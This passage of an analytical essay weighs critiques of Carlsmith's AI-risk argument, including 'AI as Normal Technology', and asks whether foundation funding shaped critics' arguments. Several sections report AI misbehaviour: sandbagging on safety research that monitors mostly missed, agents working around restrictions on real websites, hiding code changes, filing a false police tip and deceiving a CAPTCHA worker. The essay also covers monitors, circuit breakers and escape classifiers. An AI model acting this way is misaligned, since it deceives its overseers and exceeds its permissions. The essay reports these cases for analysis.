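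The chain must also end in a threat, and misaligned AI is one candidate. Carlsmith hopes that AI accidents would prompt a strong response, but such a response depends on working governments. If democracies are losing the ability to coordinate, his disempowerment premise is more likely to be true. AlgorithmWatch's chain would therefore fit quite easily inside the risk argument, although AlgorithmWatch presents it as competing for longtermists' attention.

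The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea more fully in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Kasirzadeh calls the familiar story, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over, the decisive hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI build up and reinforce one another, weakening economic and political institutions. Eventually, a shock that humanity might have survived a few decades earlier causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

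AlgorithmWatch describes a single causal chain that starts with rights violations, while Kasirzadeh describes several kinds of damage that interact. For example, an economic crisis could be worse in a country where people no longer trust the news. They also disagree about the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety. Loi and colleagues say near-term and long-term perspectives will stay "structurally at odds" until longtermists change their methods. Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can help reconcile them, because work on present harms may also reduce existential risk.

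The difficult step in both accounts is showing that the damage would be permanent. Germany lost its democracy in 1933, and West Germany had a new one by 1949. Damage to institutions becomes an existential catastrophe only if something stops people from repairing it, as a dictatorship might if AI surveillance made revolt impossible. A hostile AI system could also prevent repair. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in Toronto that such a system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. The confusion would presumably be worst where citizens already distrusted all three.

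## "AI as Normal Technology" and its objections to the premises

Unlike AlgorithmWatch, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute several of Carlsmith's premises in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to transform the economy. They also think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

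Narayanan and Kapoor both come from research close to present harms. In an earlier paper, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe the essay as a shift from that work toward AI's medium-term effects. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on current problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Some critics of AI still reject the essay's label. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk in November 2026 called *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

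Narayanan and Kapoor have only loose known links to the foundations. The Knight Foundation, which also gave to the 2017 AI ethics fund, and Columbia set up the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2016 and committed $60 million to it. Narayanan was a visiting researcher there in 2022 and 2023. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the pair published in May 2026, lists Kapoor as a senior fellow at Mozilla, whose foundation is a partner in Humanity AI. The 2025 essay lists no sponsor. None of the Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar grants described earlier went to the institute or to either author, though those foundations may have supported the institute's other work.

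### Why a new method changes little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people usually lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new workplaces, habits and laws.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, factory owners saw little gain in productivity, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. AI may be following the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

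Safety concerns slow diffusion further. The health software company Epic developed a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

This argument mainly challenges Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, high-impact failures and disempowerment, because slow diffusion would give people time to find dangerous faults before any system had much power. It hardly challenges his first premise, timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, and they say the argument would hold however fast new methods arrived.

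"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will learn some skills slowly. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people. However, hacking, one of Carlsmith's examples of an ability that brings power, is closer to chess than to driving, because a system can practise repeatedly on copies of software without hurting anyone.

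The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. He objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In his group's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a company can use its own model for research without anyone's permission.

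Later evidence supports each side on a different question. Furman's doubts about productivity gains support the view that AI spreads slowly through the economy. But Claude does a fast-growing share of Anthropic's own research, and this matters more for the risk argument because an AI company can build an APS system without waiting for hospitals or factories to change.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor want to replace the word "intelligence" with "capability", meaning what a system can do, and "power", meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In their account, people lose control only if growing capability gives AI systems a great deal of power and the systems then use it against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will get power, so they work on alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power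 away from such systems. Carlsmith's defenders could recognise this as a direct objection to the disempowerment premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a system could not easily talk its operators into releasing it, which would remove one way for it to gain power. But an APS system needs to excel at only some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list.

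Alexander sees no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to be at the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, before researchers identified superforecasters and then found better ways to combine their predictions. This example shows that a past limit was wrong, but not how much further forecasting can improve. Researchers can at least test the prediction that the limit is at the human level.

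A more serious problem is that comparing AI with AI-assisted people assumes the assistants are on the people's side. If a company's monitoring system has the same hidden objectives as the agent it monitors, adding it to the human team doesn't help. Alexander similarly thinks defence fails if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned.

### Why they expect people to keep control

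Discussions of control often concentrate on two extremes. One is to have a person approve every action, which is slow and usually turns the person into a rubber stamp. The other is to align a model and leave safety decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods in between, many of them familiar from engineering and computer security:

- Auditors test a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards.
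- Monitors alert a person when the system departs from expected behaviour.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Access rules give it only the data and tools it needs for its task.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will use such methods because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Its example is driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and later shut down, and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. This argument is partly an objection to the incentives premise, since companies may want capable systems without wanting to leave them unsupervised. It also makes the fourth and fifth premises less likely.

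Four car companies are a small sample, and a car crash is easy to notice and blame on somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media turned out differently, because researchers still disagree about how much harm its algorithms do and companies faced little pressure to fix them. An AI system quietly gathering power would be more like social media. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, which is a large omission because military strategy is one of Carlsmith's examples and armed forces may accept risks that a taxi company would not.

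Alexander agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level. For AI beyond that level, he compares the problem to espionage, where good passwords may stop an ordinary criminal but an intelligence agency must also ask whether its own staff work for the enemy. His reply makes the dispute depend largely on how capable AI becomes, a question Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped to make less important by focusing on power.

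### Misalignment as one risk among several

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss five kinds of risk: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and broader social damage such as inequality and mass surveillance. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative. They would defend against it largely as they would against misuse, by securing the computers, laboratories and infrastructure that a dangerous system might attack.

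Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" as a technical term for a risk that may turn out to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further observation could settle the matter. More research would not resolve a forecast of nuclear war in the same way, because the forecast mostly reflects events that have not yet happened. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that research could show to be false.

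"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether a company would give great power to a system that misunderstands instructions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. This is a good objection to stories about machines that take orders too literally, and it makes the third and fourth premises less likely. But Carlsmith is more worried about a system that understands what its developers want and behaves well until it has enough power.

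In that case, "AI as Normal Technology" describes deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep further defences outside the model. Evidence from 2026 tests the essay's optimism about these methods more directly than any other part of the essay.

Alexander calls the category of speculative risk incoherent, since someone who knew the future would also put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%. He adds that even if the category were coherent, such risks would not deserve less attention. In early 2020, some people dismissed the risk of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. The asteroid YR4 also supports his second point, since astronomers kept observing it until they knew, even though the true risk might have been zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also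 want more research to reduce uncertainty about AI, so they differ from Alexander mainly over what to do in the meantime.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Governments can pay for security testing at hospitals and power companies, protect whistleblowers, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign state or a misaligned system. If they work, they make the fourth and fifth premises less likely to be true.

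Non-proliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on releasing models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also argue that it would concentrate AI in a few companies, so one flaw or theft could have wide effects. In the May 2026 essay they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a material governments can track.

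These objections are to a policy and leave open whether AI will seek power. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their claim that inequality and similar problems matter more than catastrophe also depends on AI being normal. This objection about priorities therefore rests on objections to the premises, which they, unlike AlgorithmWatch, supply first.

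### Three ways to estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their objections. However, their doubts fall mostly on the same premises as the superforecasters' did. A reader who took the superforecasters' figures for high-impact failures and disempowerment, and Carlsmith's original figures for everything else, would get a total of about 0.25%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0025

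Narayanan and Kapoor would not want a government to use that probability of existential risk either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

Inductive estimates are based on similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, can predict car accidents from the records of comparable drivers. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but neither indicates how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine.

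A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model of how an event would happen. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate the frequency of large ones and use physics to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming it needs as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct date would not settle whether people could control it.

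That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgment. Carlsmith's estimates are subjective even though he divides the question into six parts. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows the participants' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
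|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster with a good record might still deserve trust, but they argue that ordinary records cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second is wrong about only one event in a hundred if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are small. With ε = 0.01 as the floor, the average difference in their scores is about ε² under the common logarithmic scoring rule. Random variation hides a gap that small until each has made roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts:

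1/0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

The calculation is sound for an average over all forecasts, but they go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable. An evaluator can look only at the events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If 300 of these were independent and none happened, the forecaster was probably exaggerating, since the chance of that result with a true probability of 1% is about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

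Even so, a good record of forecasting 300 rare storms or coups may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown skill at forecasting this event, and that a minister should not treat 3% as a measurement. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make it possible to check who has been right about AI's progress. That is true of forecasts with near dates, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI's milestones and economic effects.

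The policy conclusion of "AI as Normal Technology" is harder to defend. The paper argues that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, partly because restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. But that prediction is also a judgment about unprecedented events, with no reference class or reliable model behind it. The conclusion rests on the view that a government must justify any limit on freedom to people who reasonably disagree. Safety engineers instead put the burden of proof on the builder, and uncertainty about the risk cannot settle which rule to follow.

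### Common ground with the AI 2027 authors

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

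The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, because they think a system could reach that level only by learning from use in the real world. Neither side expected AI to discover new science independently by early 2029, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 have already contradicted that forecast.

All of them agree that alignment is unsolved. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss, and advise people to treat every system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept much of Carlsmith's third premise. They can still call catastrophic misalignment speculative, because they think people can keep misaligned systems from having enough power to cause a catastrophe. The statement says that AI should not control critical systems such as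 data centres or nuclear weapons, but agreement on this recommendation does not ensure that companies and governments will follow it.

### Misaligned behaviour in 2026

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

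One incident supports both sides. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so a defence outside the model worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable", and Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in monitoring assumes that somebody notices in time to intervene.

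Other incidents look more like ordinary accidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The model may have done roughly what it was instructed to do, so such cases are weak evidence of misalignment, but they show how easily the isolation of a test environment can fail.

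Anthropic's response was close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company built a classifier that recognises attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier works reliably, it will be evidence that engineers can solve some of these problems without first solving alignment. However, Anthropic built it after the incidents, and developers might not have time to respond to a more powerful system.

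Deception is a harder test of the essay's argument. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that altered records and hid a code change. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts and said that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right.

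OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause. This counts against the expectation that better AI would make deception easier to detect, and it makes the alignment premise more likely. It is also troubling because the affected work included research meant to keep AI under control. But OpenAI did uncover the problem by comparing matched tasks, after staff had seen the model abandon working solutions. A model that does poor work on some tasks has not gained power by doing so, and the finding is therefore little evidence about disempowerment.

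### What the authors have revised

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed export controls among the non-proliferation policies that governments should reject. By May 2026 they considered controls on chips a "modest intervention" about which reasonable people could disagree, and thought limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. They explained that the slow diffusion of AI protects jobs but does little against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They also warned that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

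Their view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has changed more in emphasis than in substance. In 2025 they already conceded that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this was more likely if such self-improvement occurred. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) made this condition part of the thesis, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He still denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

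In November, Narayanan, Kapoor and the researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect institutions to limit the pace of change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But they now list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects society needs evidence about. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no need to plan for what might come after AI's normal period.

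## Whether the funding shaped the arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor have only loose links to Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, and they have examined the premises of the risk argument far more thoroughly than DAIR or AI Now. Readers may therefore suspect that the foundations paid for a particular kind of criticism. The funding could have affected the arguments in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

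Selection means that a foundation picks people who already hold a view, so their criticism should predate their grants. Influence means that grantees write something they would not have written without the money, so their views should shift after it arrives. Amplification means that the money pays for more staff, papers and publicity on one side of a dispute, which spreads the grantees' views without changing them. Only influence would give readers a reason to doubt an author's sincerity. None of the three would show that an argument is wrong, since inferring that from its funding would be the genetic fallacy.

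### Grants and early criticisms

The table compares the start of foundation support for five of the funded critics with an early published criticism by each.

| Author | Start of foundation support | Early criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | 2021, DAIR's founding grants | November 2022, *Wired* article on effective altruism and AI safety |
| Meredith Whittaker | 2017, AI Now | June 2023, the "ghost story" complaint |
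| Deborah Raji | By about 2020, as a researcher at AI Now | About 2020, the paper with Dobbe on *Concrete Problems* |
| Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West | 2017, for the institute they now direct | By June 2025, *Artificial Power* |

The funding came before the criticism in nearly every case, as we would expect if it had influenced the arguments, but the gaps are long. Foundations had supported AI Now for about six years before Whittaker called existential risk a ghost story, and by then she was running the messaging service Signal. Most of the criticism came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when journalists began asking people across AI about extinction. Gebru wrote her *Wired* article just after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a leading donor to effective altruism. These events explain the timing better than the grants do.

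Some of the criticism predates the funding. Kate Crawford, AI Now's other founder, argued in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about an existential threat distracted from problems AI was already causing. She worked for Microsoft at the time, and AI Now did not yet exist. Bender and Koller published their argument about form and meaning before DAIR opened, and Khlaaf published hers about safety engineering before she joined AI Now.

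The record therefore fits better with the view that foundations chose researchers who were already sceptical of existential risk than with the view that funding made them sceptical, although the foundations may not have been selecting for views on extinction. In 2021 DAIR's donors praised its work on discrimination and its independence from companies. Someone who thinks AI does harm because of companies' decisions is unlikely to be persuaded by arguments about dangers from the machines' own goals. A foundation that supports many such people will fund many sceptics of existential risk, even if it never asks for their views on it.

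If the funding influenced anyone, it was most likely Khlaaf, because her writing on safety engineering became more political after the move. But her new employer and new co-author also cared about the politics of AI, and nobody can separate their effect from the donors'.

### The cost of antagonising a donor

Gebru has described pressure from donors herself. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* quotes an article she wrote for *The Guardian* when the institute opened, in which she complained that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control "big philanthropy". If she antagonised a potential funder, she wrote, "it is not only my job on the line", but her colleagues' jobs too. DAIR planned to protect its independence by earning some of its income from consulting.

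This is testimony that money can affect what an author dares to say. But the fear she describes would lead an author to stay silent rather than attack existential-risk arguments. Those attacks probably ended any hope DAIR had of support from Open Philanthropy, by far the larger source of money, so it seems unlikely that Gebru made them to please the field's richest donors.

It is harder to know what grantees have left unsaid about their own donors, because there is no record of it. Ford and Omidyar, for example, bought stakes in Anthropic, and a grantee who thought this was a mistake would have had a reason not to say so.

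### Critics without this money

Critics with no known support from these foundations are a useful comparison. One is El Louadi of the University of Tunis, whose *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) names no funder. He examines each step of the risk argument, starting with the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems will design ever better successors. He objects that no system had sustained such improvement by November 2025, that people had devised every major new architecture since 2023, and that performance had risen smoothly with computing power.

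These are premise objections, though not all are good. El Louadi notes that yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. He also counts sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence against one, although for most of that time no computer could have produced one. His claim that people control every stage of AI research has become harder to defend since Claude began leading part of that work at Anthropic. Carlsmith's premises also do not require an intelligence explosion.

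El Louadi then makes the political objection as forcefully as AI Now does, calling the risk argument an "ideological distraction" from concentrated power and a financial bubble. A writer can reach that conclusion without Ford's money, but El Louadi takes much of the objection from Whittaker, so he is not a fully independent case. Foundations may have amplified the argument by helping it reach authors they never paid.

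The German research ministry paid for the other comparison text, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), which examined the assumptions behind 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil selected the papers from 233 search results, and at least two of the three read each one. Many of the papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious or sentient. Hardly any discussed the chips, money and political conditions on which AI development depends. Progress could stall if any of these were lacking, so the omission is relevant to the timelines premise.

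The review contains all four kinds of objection. Bareis and colleagues also say that attention given to one future is taken from present problems, that companies promote AGI to raise their own value, and that longtermism underlies much of the literature. They are sometimes careless, as when they list the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who moved the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking, though he campaigns against slowing AI down. The weak assumptions they find in many papers do not refute the best version of the argument, since Carlsmith's version does not depend on consciousness.

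### Grantees who differ from one another

If the foundations' money produced a shared position, their grantees should agree more than they do. The Brookings Institution published *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) seven months before it received $2 million from MacArthur in February 2026. The article bases its case against the timelines premise on the AAAI survey and on diminishing returns from larger training runs. It recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent harms.

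However, the Brookings article also explains at length why alignment is difficult. One AI agent, trained to collect points in a racing game, learned to go round in circles instead of finishing the race. GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA by telling a hired worker that it was a person with impaired vision. The article considers it "extremely risky" to develop generally intelligent systems until researchers make progress on such problems, which means it accepts much of Carlsmith's third premise. Its optimism about timing has not lasted, because it relied on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research.

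The article's disclosure names Meta as a donor, and the text twice relies on Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. People often cite coincidences like this as evidence of influence. But LeCun is among the most cited researchers in AI, so an author with no connection to Meta might well have quoted him.

Partnership on AI, a May 2026 grantee of Humanity AI, has technology companies among its members. In October 2023 it published guidance for AI developers that recommends stricter safeguards for the most capable models. Data & Society lists it as one of its own funders for 2018.

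An institute with many donors risks less by offending one of them. Data & Society lists 16 sources of support for 2024, including the US National Science Foundation. DAIR got more than half of its initial funding from Ford and MacArthur, so donor influence would be more likely there.

| Critics | Main known support | Premise | Priority | Political | Origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR authors, 2023 | Ford, MacArthur and allies | Brief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
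| AI Now, 2025 | Ford, MacArthur and allies | Yes | Brief | Yes | No |
| Brookings, 2025 | Meta and others | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Universities | Yes | Yes | Brief | No |
| El Louadi, 2025 | None named | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bareis and colleagues, 2026 | German government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six texts are too few to establish a pattern, and choosing different ones might have changed the table. In these six, critics make political objections with or without foundation money, and AI Now disputes a premise despite its foundation funding. The DAIR reply engages least with the premises, but it was written within days, for the press.

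### Two fields that seldom meet

Roytburg and Miller found that most researchers in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate mainly within their own field, whoever funds them, so grants to a few institutes cannot explain the pattern. They started with 102,329 conference papers, used keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating within safety, and ethics researchers did 68.2% within ethics. The overall figure is higher, at 83%, because it counts each collaboration between the fields once, while the separate figures count it against both fields.

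They also measured what share of cross-field pairs of researchers were linked by a chain of up to five co-authorships. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Their claim that a few people connect the fields has weaker support. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so a few authors would dominate such a network anyway. The study measures co-authorship, so it does not show whether a critic has read Carlsmith closely or cited him. It also does not record funding.

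*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, one of whom works at Data & Society, shows how differently the fields describe harm. A language model classified 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts as mentioning harm to people or social groups, and no safety abstracts as naming Black communities. Silva and Oduro attribute this neglect partly to the eugenic roots that Gebru and Torres describe.

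Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Far more were about understanding how models work or making them resist misuse. This counts against the idea that AI safety is preoccupied with the apocalypse, though fear of catastrophe may motivate some of that research even if the abstracts don't mention it.

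Ignorance of the risk argument is another possible reason for not engaging with it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the people he had emailed. Two thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers. Asked about instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract misreports the 21% as everyone who had heard of it.)

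Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field tested this by randomly assigning respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed their views much. But only 87 people remained by that stage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. The ERA Fellowship, a programme for AI safety researchers, paid for the work and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample, so anyone who distrusts research because of its funding has the same reason to be wary of this survey.

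The survey is also relevant to how critics are classified. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, so a critic who considers the risks overstated may still think researchers should be concerned about them.

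### Training, audience and mission

A critic's training predicts the kind of objection they raise better than their donor does. Bender, a linguist, argued about meaning. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, asked for hazards and thresholds, and Torres, a philosopher, looked for ideologies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had spent years studying predictive software that failed in use, argued that deployment would be slow. Each critic applied methods learned before or apart from any grant for criticising existential-risk arguments.

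Audience also affects how much a piece can cover. A short public reply to an open letter in the news has little room to discuss six premises, while a long essay for a university institute has plenty. This may explain much of the difference between the DAIR authors in 2023 and Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025.

The organisation's mission is probably the strongest of these explanations for AI Now. The AI Now Institute says its approach is to use "actionable policy windows" and to "advance narratives" that set a long-term strategy. An organisation that campaigns against corporate power will naturally ask who gains from a claim, and may do so before asking whether the claim is true. But donors choose which missions to support, so this explanation does not rule out selection by donors. A MacArthur officer who wanted more scrutiny of technology companies could choose AI Now for its mission and, in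 doing so, also fund the political objection.

### The same test for the other side

People who accept the risk argument have not always answered their critics either. *Whose Safety?* quotes two replies from 2023. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, asked about Gebru's warnings, said that being overtaken by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both men ranked the problems but did not answer the complaint that companies are avoiding responsibility for the problems they ranked lower.

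Others did respond in detail. For example, Swoboda and colleagues addressed the argument that existential risk is a distraction, and Alexander addressed the argument that AI is a normal technology. But Brennan's reply to the TESCREAL paper ignored its best technical argument, and few people have replied to the safety engineers.

According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, the funder gave $225,000 in August 2023 to essays with new considerations that could affect its views on AI timelines and risk. This was a good way to find objections to the premises of existential-risk arguments, but someone who thought Open Philanthropy itself had too much influence would have had less reason to enter.

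Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought that complaint to a wide audience two months later. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. The three senators who led AI legislation for the Senate majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

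Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said that those eligible for consideration included people who shared its concern with global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The eligibility wording is more direct evidence of selection than anything in the Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar grant records described earlier.

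Evidence of influence is weaker. Several of the offices told Politico that senators or senior staff made the decisions, though they had an interest in saying so, and Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow inserted. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but "covertly" is too strong because Horizon listed fellows' placements on its website. A former congressman quoted by Politico more reasonably said that paying fellows through a separate institute obscured where they came from.

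In 2023, Open Philanthropy had closer financial ties to an AI company than the Ford Foundation did. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Raji told Politico that licensing, which some researchers funded by Open Philanthropy favoured, would entrench companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those same companies, and Moskovitz promised to give any returns to charity. Raji may be right about licensing, but her objection is political and doesn't settle whether the models are dangerous.

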